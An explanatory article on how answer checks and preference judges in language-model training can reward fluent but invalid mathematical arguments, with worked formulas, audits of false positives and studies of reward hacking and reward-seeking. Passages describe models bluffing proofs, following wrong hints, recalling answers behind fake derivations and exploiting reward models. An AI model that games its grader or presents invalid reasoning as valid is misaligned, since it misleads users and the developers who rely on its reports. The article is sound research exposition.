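# How outcome-judged preference training rewards plausible but invalid justifications

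## What is an invalid justification, and how does a judge's verdict train a model?

Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do much of their training through preference training. The model writes something, a judge scores it or compares it with an alternative, and an algorithm makes the model more likely to write what the judge favoured. The judge may be a person, another model or a short program. When the output is an argument, the judge may assess the argument itself, or only its conclusion and how well it reads. The reasoning offered for a conclusion is its justification. A justification is valid when every step follows from earlier steps or from accepted facts, so that together they establish the conclusion. An argument can read well and reach a true conclusion without being valid, as a simple example from number theory shows.

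### One theorem, two arguments

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, studied four attempts to prove that for any positive integer n, if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3. University students had submitted the attempts on a take-home test, and only one is a proof. Selden and Selden analysed all four line by line and asked eight other students which were proofs.

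The author of that one supposes that n is not a multiple of 3. Then n leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 on division by 3, so n = 3k + 1 or n = 3k + 2 for some whole number k, zero or more. Squaring gives:

(3k + 1)² = 9k² + 6k + 1 = 3(3k² + 2k) + 1

(3k + 2)² = 9k² + 12k + 4 = 3(3k² + 4k + 1) + 1

Either way n² is one more than a multiple of 3, so it is not a multiple of 3. A number whose square is a multiple of 3 must therefore be one itself. (The student in fact took 3k to be positive, which skips n = 1 and n = 2. Starting k at zero mends this, and Selden and Selden count the argument as a proof.)

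They call another attempt "The Gap". Its author lets n² = 3x, where x is an integer, and notes that 3 therefore divides n². The author then rewrites the equation as n·n = 3x and immediately concludes that 3 divides n.

The algebra is correct and the conclusion is true. But every step up to n·n = 3x only restates that n² is a multiple of 3, and the next step claims that n is a multiple of 3. That step requires knowing that if n² is a multiple of 3, so is n, which is the theorem itself. Selden and Selden write that filling the gap "would amount to proving the theorem".

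Replacing 3 with 4 exposes the hole. "n·n = 4x, thus 4 divides n" reads just as smoothly but is false, because 6·6 = 4·9 and 4 does not divide 6. The case proof visibly fails for 4, since (4k + 2)² = 4(4k² + 4k + 1) is a multiple of 4 although 4k + 2 is not. The case proof therefore depends on a property of 3 that 4 lacks, and The Gap does not use any such property.

A generous reader could fill the gap in the student's proof with a fact mathematicians know: a prime that divides a product divides one of the factors. The conclusion then follows from n·n = 3x in one step. A reason that justifies a step is called a warrant, and good proofs often leave warrants unstated. But this student never cites the fact or mentions that 3 is prime, so a reader who supplies it has done the exercise for the student. What counts as an accepted fact depends on the audience, and other cases will be less clear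 than this one.

A judge can't tell these two arguments apart by their conclusions, because both reach the same true statement, which the exercise supplied in advance. A judge who goes by fluency may well prefer The Gap, which is short and tidy and ends by restating the theorem, while the case proof leaves a good deal implicit and, in Selden and Selden's view, could be clearer. Only a judge who checks whether each step follows will find the fault, which lies in a single step.

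An argument can also fail by proving a different theorem. A third student attempt, "The Converse", supposes that n² is a multiple of 3, jumps to n = 3m, and computes n² = 3(3m²). Apart from the jump and a slip in the last line, it is a sound proof that the square of a multiple of 3 is a multiple of 3, which is true but is the wrong theorem. To notice this, a judge has to compare the beginning and end of the argument with the theorem, not just check the algebra line by line. The proof should start by supposing that n² is a multiple of 3 and end by concluding that n is too. Selden and Selden call this structure a proof framework.

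### From a verdict to a changed model

In the classic form of preference training a judge sees a prompt and two outputs and picks one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook of these methods, builds the mathematics on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every output has a hidden score r and that the judge's choices are a noisy reflection of the scores:

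P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

With equal scores, the chance is 50%. A lead of 1 raises it to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to about 95%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the chance, and no particular score separates valid arguments from invalid ones. If the judge compares two invalid proofs, one still wins, and its score rises relative to the other's.

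Nobody can observe the scores directly, so developers train a reward model to estimate them. The reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an output into a single number. Training adjusts it to minimise −log P, where P is the probability the formula gives to the choice the judge made. The trained reward model then scores new outputs, far more than people could read. Reinforcement learning uses these scores to make the original language model more likely to produce high-scoring outputs, usually with a penalty for changing too much from its starting point.

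The training data don't include the judge's reasons. If a judge preferred The Gap to the case proof because it was shorter, the data record only that The Gap won. A reward model can still learn to score valid justifications higher if validity predicts the verdicts over many pairs, but it will learn to score shorter ones higher if brevity predicts the verdicts better.

Direct preference optimisation does without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but defines an output's score through the language model itself, as a constant times

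log (probability of the output under the model in training / its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model)

Minimising the same loss then makes the chosen output more likely relative to the rejected one. The loss uses the probability of the whole text, so the update affects every line of a winning argument, including the faulty one. Lambert also shows that a pair has more weight in the update the more the model's current ranking disagrees with the verdict, so a mistaken verdict changes the model most when the model had ranked the pair correctly.

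The judge is often a language model too. Lambert reproduces an influential judging prompt, written for the chat benchmark MT-Bench, that lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider. A careful judge might take "accuracy" to include checking each inference, but the prompt includes no instruction to do so.

Answer-rewarded training replaces preferences with a check of the final answer. The literature calls it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its reasoning model, is the best-known open account. The version called R1-Zero wrote 16 solutions to each question. For mathematics, a program compared each final answer with the reference answer and added a reward for correct formatting. The developers deliberately put no constraint on the reasoning. The algorithm,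 group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then scored each solution against its own group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, the other 12 score 0, and all are correctly formatted. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right solution gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Lambert explains that GRPO gives every token (word or word-fragment) in a solution the same advantage. If one of the four right solutions contains two mistakes that happen to cancel out, both mistakes get +1.73. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group, which is why many developers keep only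 questions that the starting model solves about 20 to 80% of the time.

The full R1 model also received preference training for general helpfulness, on 66,000 pairs that another DeepSeek model had judged. The developers had the reward model assess only the final summary shown to the user, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. They used this kind of reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps because, *DeepSeek-R1* reports, longer exposure may lead to reward hacking, in which the model gains reward by exploiting faults in the reward model without doing what the developers wanted.

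### Outcome judging and process judging

Outcome judging means comparing a final answer with a key or picking whichever output makes the better overall impression, while process judging means basing the verdict on whether the steps are valid. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), a theoretical paper, treats preferences between whole outputs as an extension of outcome supervision. This fits the data, which contain one verdict per pair of texts, but it leaves open how the judge reached each verdict. A mathematician who checks every line of two proofs before choosing one has judged the process, even though the data record only the choice.

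Reward models can be trained on outcomes or on individual steps. An outcome reward model learns to predict whether a solution has the right final answer, and Lambert notes that its training doesn't take errors in the reasoning into account. A process reward model learns from a label on each step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. Ten steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.60, but if one of them drops to 0.05, the score falls to 0.03. On The Gap, a good process reward model would give high scores to every step up to and including n·n = 3x and a low score to the next line.

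The first careful comparisons used models much weaker than today's. In 2022 Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a DeepMind model on grade-school problems. Rewarding only final answers left 23.5% of answers wrong, and imitating human-written solutions left 22.3% wrong. Among the solutions with right answers, however, human annotators found a faulty step in 19.8% of the first group and 11.4% of the second, though the margins were wide because the annotators often disagreed. Surprisingly, a reward model that had learned only from final answers agreed better with the step labels than with the answer labels, and training against it reduced the faulty share to 5.5%. A year later Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected 800,000 human labels on single steps. Their process reward model, choosing the best of many solutions,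 solved 78.2% of a set of competition problems, well ahead of an outcome reward model. In a smaller controlled test, a reward model trained on whole-solution verdicts from a step-checking judge also did better than one trained on final-answer checks, and one trained on step labels did better still. They measured success by right final answers throughout, and never used the reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions. So the result is good evidence that step labels help to pick out right answers, but only indirect evidence about how they would affect a model's arguments.

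Developers then moved toward outcome rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* avoided learned reward models, whether outcome or process, for reasoning tasks, citing reward hacking and the resources needed to retrain them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project, the team had tried process reward models early on but found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether a given step was correct. Training with an answer check raised R1-Zero's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%, and many other developers adopted the recipe. Both kinds of reward still have drawbacks. *VeriGate* (2026) describes outcome rewards as reliable when the checker is trustworthy but uninformative about steps, and process rewards as more informative but dependent on learned models that may be biased or open to hacking.

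Process judging has returned because a proof has no final answer to look up. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes training a language model to find faults in proofs, checking whether the faults it reported were real, and then using it to train the model that writes the proofs. Such judges may not need labels on individual steps. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge rewarded only for its overall verdict also got better at checking individual steps, which fits the odd finding of Uesato and colleagues. But *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey from August 2026, still names getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human annotation as the central challenge for process reward models.

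### A judge's two errors

Any judge can make two kinds of error, a wrong acceptance of an invalid argument and a wrong rejection of a valid one. We can measure both with α, the share of valid arguments that the judge accepts, and β, the share of invalid arguments that it accepts. An ideal judge has α = 1 and β = 0. A judge that accepts everything has α = β = 1, and one that tosses a coin has α = β = 0.5. By the end of their interviews, all eight of Selden and Selden's students had accepted the case proof and two had accepted The Gap, so on this one pair α = 1 and β = 0.25.

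The letters come from Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, where the judge is an answer check. There α is the chance that correct reasoning ends in the right answer and β the chance that incorrect reasoning does, and the gap between them drives the training. (The β that usually appears in the formula for direct preference optimisation is an unrelated constant.)

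For an answer check, β depends heavily on the question. Invalid reasoning about a true-or-false question reaches the right answer about half the time by luck. A lucky guess is less likely when the answer is a large number, although a solver may still find it by spotting a pattern without proving it. A solution with the right final answer and invalid reasoning is a false positive. When the task is to prove a given statement, every submission can end with that statement, so a judge who looks only at the conclusion has β = 1. The value of α can also be below 1, because a valid solution fails if the answer key is wrong. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) cites audits that found ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys in standard benchmarks.

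Suppose a judge compares a valid argument with an invalid one by privately accepting or rejecting each. The judge prefers the accepted argument if only one is accepted, and tosses a coin otherwise. If the two verdicts are independent, the judge picks the valid argument with probability 1/2 + (α − β)/2, where α and β are the probabilities of accepting the valid and the invalid argument. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, that is 80%.

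Both numbers depend on the arguments being judged as well as on the judge. A judge with a low β on obvious errors may have a high β on arguments as smooth as The Gap. Lightman and colleagues took this into account when choosing which solutions to show their human labellers. Solutions with obvious errors yielded less valuable labels, so they looked for wrong-answer solutions that their best reward model had rated highly. The model had certainly made a mistake somewhere in each of these.

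## When does rewarding the conclusion reinforce an invalid argument?

An answer check passes some invalid solutions, and training then makes those solutions more likely. It also fails many others, which training makes less likely. Wen and colleagues proved a theorem about which effect is larger. The result depends on α and β, the chances that valid and invalid reasoning, respectively, reach the right answer.

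### Why valid reasoning gains on average

Take one question that a model answers many times. A share p of the solutions are valid, and a solution earns 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if not. The mean reward μ is then:

μ = pα + (1 − p)β

The standard deviation σ equals √(μ(1 − μ)) when every reward is 0 or 1. In a large group, GRPO's average advantages come to:

valid solutions: (α − μ)/σ = (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

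invalid solutions: (β − μ)/σ = −p(α − β)/σ

If α is larger than β, the top line is positive and the bottom line is negative, so an update makes valid reasoning more likely and invalid reasoning less likely. This theorem holds even if valid solutions are rare at the start, as long as there are some.

Wen and colleagues assume that α exceeds β, and that the group is large and contains both right and wrong answers. They call the first assumption logical coherence and attribute it to the logical habits a model learns from its huge pre-training corpus. In a small group, the averages differ from the formulas but keep their signs, because a right answer always scores above a wrong one in the same group and the advantages always sum to zero.

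Suppose 30% of the solutions are valid, and the check passes 90% of valid solutions (α = 0.9) and 20% of invalid ones (β = 0.2). The mean reward is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, and the standard deviation is about 0.49. Valid solutions have an average advantage of (0.9 − 0.41)/0.49, or about +1.00, and invalid ones about −0.43. With a perfect check (α = 1 and β = 0), the average advantages would be +1.53 and −0.65, so those from the imperfect check are about two thirds as large.

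The model's average reward is 0.41, of which 0.14 comes from invalid solutions. So 34% of the rewarded solutions are invalid, and each gets an advantage of +1.20, the same as a valid solution with the right answer. Invalid solutions have a negative average advantage only because four in five of them reach the wrong answer and get −0.83 each.

The balance shifts as lucky answers become easier to reach. Keeping p at 0.3 and α at 0.9 gives:

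| β | Average advantage, valid | Average advantage, invalid | Invalid share of rewarded solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | +1.37 | −0.59 | 5% |
| 0.2 | +1.00 | −0.43 | 34% |
| 0.5 | +0.58 | −0.25 | 56% |
| 0.8 | +0.19 | −0.08 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 70% |

When an invalid solution has a 0.5 probability of passing the check, as on a true-or-false question, most rewarded solutions are invalid, but the theorem still holds. When that probability is 0.9, valid and invalid solutions pass equally often, so the check can't favour either.

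Wen and colleagues accept that real models initially fall short of the ideal, and they recommend first fine-tuning such models on examples of proper reasoning. They give the same explanation for DeepSeek's decision to do this for R1 after R1-Zero's readability problems.

### Invalid strategies that often succeed

The averages group all invalid reasoning together, as if every kind rose or fell at once. GRPO instead raises the probability of particular texts, and so of whatever habits produced them. Penalising a wild guess therefore does little to discourage a memorised answer, unless the two share some mechanism inside the model.

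Suppose that in 10% of all solutions the model recalls the answer from its training data and writes some reasoning around it, and that this succeeds 70% of the time. Another 60% of all solutions are invalid in other ways and succeed about 12% of the time. Together the two groups still give β = 0.2, and the mean reward is still 0.41. But recall now has an average advantage of (0.7 − 0.41)/0.49, or +0.59, so training reinforces this kind of invalid reasoning even though α is far above β.

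What happens next depends on how an advantage changes a strategy's share. The simplest assumption is that each share grows at a rate proportional to its advantage, a rule that biologists call replicator dynamics. If the success rates stay fixed, the shares then change like this:

| | Valid reasoning | Recalled answers | Other invalid reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 70% | 12% |
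| Share at the start | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Share when the mean reward reaches 0.70 | 64% | 14% | 22% |
| Share when the mean reward reaches 0.85 | 86% | 11% | 4% |

Recall spreads as long as its reward, 0.7, is above the mean. The mean rises as the weakest strategies disappear, and once it passes 0.7, recall starts to decline. Recall's share never exceeds 14%, and valid reasoning eventually dominates.

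Even in this benign case, β rises during training from 20% to 34% and then to 55%, because the invalid reasoning that lasts longest is the kind that gets right answers. There is less invalid reasoning in total, but an answer check catches a smaller share of what remains. Wen and colleagues suggest instead that β falls as spurious routes to the answer disappear, which would widen the gap and speed up learning.

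If recall instead succeeds 95% of the time and everything else stays the same, β starts at only 0.24, so the theorem's condition holds comfortably and the first update favours valid reasoning. Valid solutions rise from 30% to 68% of the total. By then recall has reached 30%, the mean reward is 0.9, and valid reasoning earns no more than that average. The valid share then declines, and recall eventually takes over. The theorem covers only one update at a time, so it does not establish Wen and colleagues' conclusion that the valid share increases monotonically. A steady rise requires α to stay above β throughout training, and training changes the mixture that determines β.

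Invalid reasoning can succeed more often than valid reasoning when the answer key contains errors. If 5% of the reference answers are wrong, valid reasoning can't score above 95%, while a model that has memorised the key repeats its mistakes and gets full marks. Length limits can also favour invalid reasoning, because a valid solution may need many pages and exceed the limit, while a remembered answer needs one line.

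Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, tested a shortcut whose success rate they could set. They trained a small language model on four-option arithmetic problems with hints such as "Another person suggested D", and rewarded it based only on whether its answer was right. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run, and a control run had no hints. They then gave the model 512 questions with wrong hints and measured how much more often it chose a wrong option when the hint pointed to it.

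Models trained on hints that were right half the time or more ended up following almost every wrong hint. When the hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, or when there were none, the effect stayed near zero. This fits the algebra, because following the hint is rewarded exactly as often as the hints are right. At 25%, following the hint is no better than guessing among four options. At 50%, it is twice as good as guessing and apparently better than this model's own arithmetic, since the model has only half a billion parameters. A model that could do the sums reliably would have gained little from following such hints. Because the prompt asked for a single letter, the experiment shows which strategy the model learned but not how training would have affected a written argument.

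This analysis simplifies real training in that Wen and colleagues use a stripped-down version of the GRPO update, and the tables above also assume that success rates are fixed and that strategies don't affect each other. A real network uses the same parameters for everything it writes, so reinforcing one solution also changes others, sometimes in useful ways. For example, a model that gets better at algebra gets better at it in all its solutions. Wen and colleagues report that valid reasoning became more common in their experiments. Their theorem is about averages, so this result is expected, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular bad habit will become less common.

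### When the question supplies the conclusion

A task of the form "prove that X" is the limiting case of the last row of the β table. Every attempt can end in X, whether or not its argument is valid, so α and β are both 1 and the model learns nothing from an answer check.

In practice, the mean reward would be slightly below 1, because a few attempts never reach the rewarded conclusion, X. The effect of the reward then depends on why those attempts fail. Suppose 15 of 16 attempts end with "therefore X" and one ends with an admission that the model couldn't justify the last step. The mean reward is 0.94 and the standard deviation is 0.24. After subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, each of the 15 gets +0.26, however bad its argument, and the honest attempt gets −3.87. The penalty is so large because failures are rare, which makes the standard deviation small.

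The check can also favor invalid proofs over valid ones. If valid proofs run longer and hit the length limit 5% of the time, while bluffs hit it 1% of the time, then α = 0.95 and β = 0.99. With 30% of the attempts valid, valid proofs have an average advantage of −0.19 and invalid ones +0.08. The theorem's condition fails, and the same formulas predict that training with this check will slowly teach the model to bluff.

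Many real questions fall between these cases. A contest problem may ask for the smallest number with some property and a proof that it is the smallest. A solver can often find the number by trying small cases, so β is high for the answer even without a proof. Changing "prove that X" to "find the value" restores signal only to the extent that the value is hard to guess.

Developers who want better proofs therefore need a judge that evaluates more than the conclusion, and what the judge evaluates will determine what the model learns.

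### Judges that read the argument

The derivation used only the fact that valid and invalid solutions earn the reward with different probabilities, so it also applies when the reward comes from a judge instead of an answer check. The judge might be a mathematician, a student, a reward model or another language model. If it accepts 90% of valid proofs and 20% of invalid ones, and 30% of the proofs are valid, the average advantages are again +1.00 for valid proofs and −0.43 for invalid ones. If the judge gives marks out of ten, α and β become the mean marks for valid and invalid proofs.

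Which invalid arguments pass depends on the judge. An answer check accepts those that happen to reach the right answer, while a hurried reader accepts those that read well. A style of bluffing that fools the reader 70% of the time would grow and shrink just as recalled answers did above, and one that fools the reader more often than a valid proof convinces them would take over.

Most preference training uses comparisons, so the judge's taste enters through the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose the hidden score of an argument is a weighted sum of three things, each either 0 or 1:

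r = 3 × (right conclusion) + 1 × (fluency) + 0.2 × (validity)

The weights are made up, but they describe a familiar kind of judge, one that puts the most weight on a correct conclusion, some on good prose, and a little on validity. When this judge compares a halting but valid argument for a right conclusion with a polished but invalid argument for a wrong one, the valid argument scores 3.2 and the invalid one scores 1. Comparisons like this make the judge look dependable, because it picks the valid argument 90% of the time.

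Now let both conclusions be right, as they always are when the task is to prove a true statement. The 3 appears on both sides and cancels. The polished invalid argument leads by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the chance that the judge prefers it is:

1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)) ≈ 0.69

So the same judge chooses the invalid argument 69% of the time. Testing a judge on pairs where only one answer is right can reveal almost nothing about how it judges proofs.

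Training can also turn a 69% preference into a much larger difference in how often the model writes each argument. Suppose a reward model reproduces the judge's scores exactly, and the developers train the model to maximise that score minus a penalty of strength λ for moving away from the starting model. At the optimum, the probability of an output with score r is its starting probability times e^(r/λ), scaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. With λ = 0.2, a lead of 0.8 in score multiplies the odds by e⁴, or about 55. If the model wrote the two arguments equally often at first, it would end up writing the polished invalid one about 55 times as often as the other. Training rarely reaches the optimum, but it moves towards it.

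Training is more likely to favour valid proofs if they also tend to be more fluent. Among proofs with the same conclusion, valid ones score higher on average unless their mean fluency is at least 0.2 lower than that of invalid ones. If 60% of each group are fluent, valid proofs average 0.8 and invalid proofs 0.6, leaving out the 3 points they share, so training favours the valid ones. If 50% of valid proofs and 80% of invalid ones are fluent, the averages are 0.7 and 0.8, and training favours the invalid ones. The second case is plausible for hard theorems, because a writer who skips the difficult step has less awkward material to explain.

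Fluency can also stop distinguishing one argument from another. Once a model writes everything well, both arguments in a pair get the full point for fluency and differ only in the 0.2 for validity. The judge then prefers the valid argument 55% of the time. This signal is weak, but it favors validity, and training could make use of it given enough comparisons. It disappears if the judge gives validity no weight, or if the judge keeps finding other qualities to reward, such as confidence or brevity.

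### Which traits spread

Wen and colleagues' proof that answer-rewarded training makes valid reasoning more common never uses the meaning of "valid". The same proof shows that neat headings become more common if solutions that have them are right more often than solutions that don't. It therefore doesn't support the claim that this training is "uniquely structured to incentivize logical integrity" specifically.

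Soubki and colleagues put this in general form. Let s be any measurable trait of an output, and let ω be the factor by which one training step multiplies that output's probability. The average of ω over the model's outputs is 1, since the probabilities still have to sum to 1. The new average of the trait is the old average of ω × s, so:

change in the average trait = average of (ω × s) − average of s = Cov(ω, s)

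Cov is the covariance, which is positive when training tends to make outputs with more of the trait more likely. The formula is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes a trait's average in a population. Soubki and colleagues call a trait a hitchhiker if it spreads or shrinks this way even though the reward doesn't target it.

The theorem follows when s is 1 for valid solutions and 0 for the rest, and each step multiplies a solution's probability by 1 plus a tenth of its advantage. In the first worked example, the valid share then rises from 30% to 33%. The same step can also make another trait more common, whether that trait causes right answers or merely accompanies them. If 80% of the right solutions and 50% of the wrong ones sound confident, the share of confident solutions rises from 62% to 64%, although nobody rewarded confidence.

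Soubki and colleagues first checked this in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. They gave every response a trait and a hidden quality, and only the quality affected its chance of reward. The trait spread when it was positively correlated with quality and declined when the correlation was negative. In the experiment with hints, the equation accounted for the growth in hint-following to within 0.033 on a scale where 1 means always following.

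They also tracked 15 features of a language model's internal activity as it trained on grade-school word problems for 20 steps. They chose the features by how well each had predicted a right answer before training. Features that had gone with right answers generally grew stronger and those that had gone with wrong answers generally weakened, mostly in the first three to five steps. The predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98, but close agreement is expected because the equation is an identity. Using it requires knowing how each step changed the probabilities, so it explains a change after the fact and can't forecast a training run, as Soubki and colleagues point out.

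One suggested fix is to subtract a penalty from the reward for any unwanted trait. This is feasible for length or flattery. But to penalise invalid arguments, a developer must be able to detect them, which already requires a process judge.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, goes further towards forecasting. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward, where the model works out what will score well and does that.

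The mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL* helps explain why. It starts from the same kind of average as Wen and colleagues' μ, with reward-seeking in place of valid reasoning, and adds two effects that their theorem leaves out: success rates improve with practice, some faster than others, and what a model learns in one environment can carry over to others. A habit that transfers is reinforced in every environment, so if the training is varied enough, even a very rare one can come to dominate tricks that work in only one environment.

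Varying the training questions has mixed effects on invalid arguments. It should limit recall, because remembering the answer to one question doesn't help with the next. But it should help spread both valid reasoning and the habit of writing whatever the grader will accept, since both are useful on every question. Which of the two training favors again depends on which earns the reward more often, and therefore on the judge.

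Evidence that training that rewards answers produces reward-seeking is still thin and inconsistent. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported signs of it in one of OpenAI's models, but vigji repeated the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026).

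## How often do right answers rest on invalid reasoning, and does training change it?

Checking final answers can't show how many of the accepted solutions use invalid reasoning, so someone has to read them. For *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) recruited four PhD students to read solutions to problems from four mathematics benchmarks. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, a small model, wrote the solutions after answer-rewarded training. Of 403 solutions with the right final answer, the students judged 152 (38%) invalid.

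### Six kinds of false positive

Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of the ways in which such solutions go wrong, and the annotators' reading refined it. The final list has six kinds, with 131 cases in all:

| Kind | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | 34 | Dividing by x without checking that x is not zero, when the solution happens to be x = 2 |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 |
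| Inductive overgeneralisation | 21 | Checking that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, then concluding that it always is |
| Miracle steps | 21 | Writing the correct x = 1003 after several confused lines that don't lead to it |
| Unverified assumptions | 18 | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, when the largest area does belong to an equilateral triangle |
| Outcome irrelevance | 15 | Finding x = −5 instead of x = 5, when the question asks for the absolute value of x |

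Some of the coincidences are elaborate. In one problem, each round of a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the question is where it started. The model worked backwards but counted each movement as a whole round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. Its answer was still correct because every two rounds return the point to where it was, but the model didn't mention this in its solution.

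One solution can also combine several faults. Asked for every pair of functions satisfying an equation, the model tried two pairs that failed, then wrote down the right one, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without deriving it. It checked it only for n = 1 and, after a further miscalculation, declared it the only solution.

The six kinds of flaw differ in how much of the reasoning is missing. A solver who divides by x without ruling out zero may need only one more line, whereas a miracle step leaves out the whole derivation. Neglected preconditions and irrelevant errors make up 49 of the 131 cases, so a marker who excused those would find a much lower rate than 38%.

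Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, were more lenient. They asked annotators to look for skipped steps, logical errors, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts, but let them ignore small errors that didn't affect the answer. The annotators still found false positives across the 2024 Llama and Qwen2.5-Math models tested.

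In both audits, false positives were more common on harder problems. Wang and colleagues found that the rate for their largest mathematical model rose on more difficult benchmarks. In Mang and colleagues' labels, which also cover a second version of their model, annotators rejected 14% of right-answer solutions on MATH500, a set of school competition problems, and 53% on the harder OlympiadBench.

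Model size alone didn't prevent false positives. On AIME, an American math competition for strong school students, a model specialized for math with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower rate than a general-purpose Llama model with 70 billion. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the Llama model's skipped steps and logical errors.

Lucky answers matter more when a model gets many attempts. Researchers often report Pass@N, the share of problems a model solves at least once in N attempts. A model with a 1% chance of reaching an answer by luck on each attempt has a 92% chance of doing so at least once in 256 attempts. Wang and colleagues found that false positives affected Pass@N more than the accuracy of a single solution chosen by a reward model. Mang and colleagues' answer-trained model solved about 58% of the AIME 2024 problems at least once in 1,024 attempts, but only 27%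 when Gemini also had to approve the reasoning.

### Answers without reasoning

The earlier example of recalled answers assumed that a model can reach an answer by some route other than the reasoning it writes. Mang and colleagues tested this by making their model give a final answer with no working. They collected its 64 top candidates using beam search, which keeps a running list of the most probable outputs. The right answer was among the 64 for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. It was among them for 83% of the problems on which the model had written a miracle step, compared with 63% of the problems with other kinds of false positive.

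Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 64 different random candidates would include the right one only 6% of the time. The actual candidates varied with the problem; when the answer was 809, they included 1012, 675, 1350 and 808. Many OlympiadBench answers are formulas or functions, which are harder to guess than a number, yet the success rate there was similar.

Mang and colleagues think the model memorised some of the answers during pre-training, so a failing derivation can still end with the remembered answer. They accept that the evidence is only a correlation, and that easy problems or rough estimates may explain part of it. A model may also do some of the calculation internally without writing it down. In all these cases, it can reach the right answer without relying on the written argument.

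### Audits of stronger models

Mang and colleagues also gave 32 problems to four leading models of 2025, took one solution from each and had people check the reasoning:

| Model | Right answers | Invalid among them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 29 | 4 (14%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 26 | 11 (42%) |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 (48%) |

These rates don't apply to ordinary problems. Mang and colleagues chose the 32 problems because their small model had reached the right answer to each at least once in 32 attempts, but never by valid reasoning. The set therefore favours problems whose answers are easier to find than to justify. It is also small, so the rates are imprecise. GPT-5 had 4 invalid solutions out of 29, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 31%.

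The errors were subtler than a cancelled digit. In one problem, four points lie on a line, and all four models overlooked some of the possible orders. In another, Gemini and Claude calculated terms until a value repeated, then claimed without proof that the pattern was periodic. The figure for o4-mini may be too high, because its solutions were so terse that the annotators sometimes couldn't tell whether a step was wrong or just left out.

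Current models are much stronger. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 91 of 100 questions correctly in a single run in September 2026. The score is based on final answers, so it doesn't show how many of the 91 rest on valid reasoning.

Experts who re-graded six physics benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found errors in the opposite direction, with correct answers marked wrong. All six benchmarks had flaws, including wrong reference solutions, ambiguous questions and grading mistakes, and the published scores substantially understated what the models could do. Training on such questions would sometimes penalise correct reasoning. These results don't give a value for β, and nobody can infer one for GPT-6 from a model with 4 billion parameters.

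### Does answer-rewarded training make reasoning more valid?

An audit of a trained model doesn't show what the training changed. Wen and colleagues, whose theorem predicts that valid reasoning gains on average when α exceeds β, compared a model before and after training. They wanted to explain why an untrained model, given enough attempts at each problem, often gets as many right answers as its answer-trained version, or more. Some researchers had concluded that the training adds no new ability and only makes existing solutions more frequent. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the untrained model's right answers were lucky.

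Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if the chain of thought (the written reasoning) and the final answer are both right. Suppose a model makes G attempts at a problem and D of them succeed in this sense. The chance that K attempts drawn from the G include at least one success is:

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K)

C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. Ordinary Pass@K uses the same formula with the number of right answers in place of D. If 10 of 100 attempts have the right answer but only 2 of those have valid reasoning, Pass@10 is 67% and CoT-Pass@10 is 19%.

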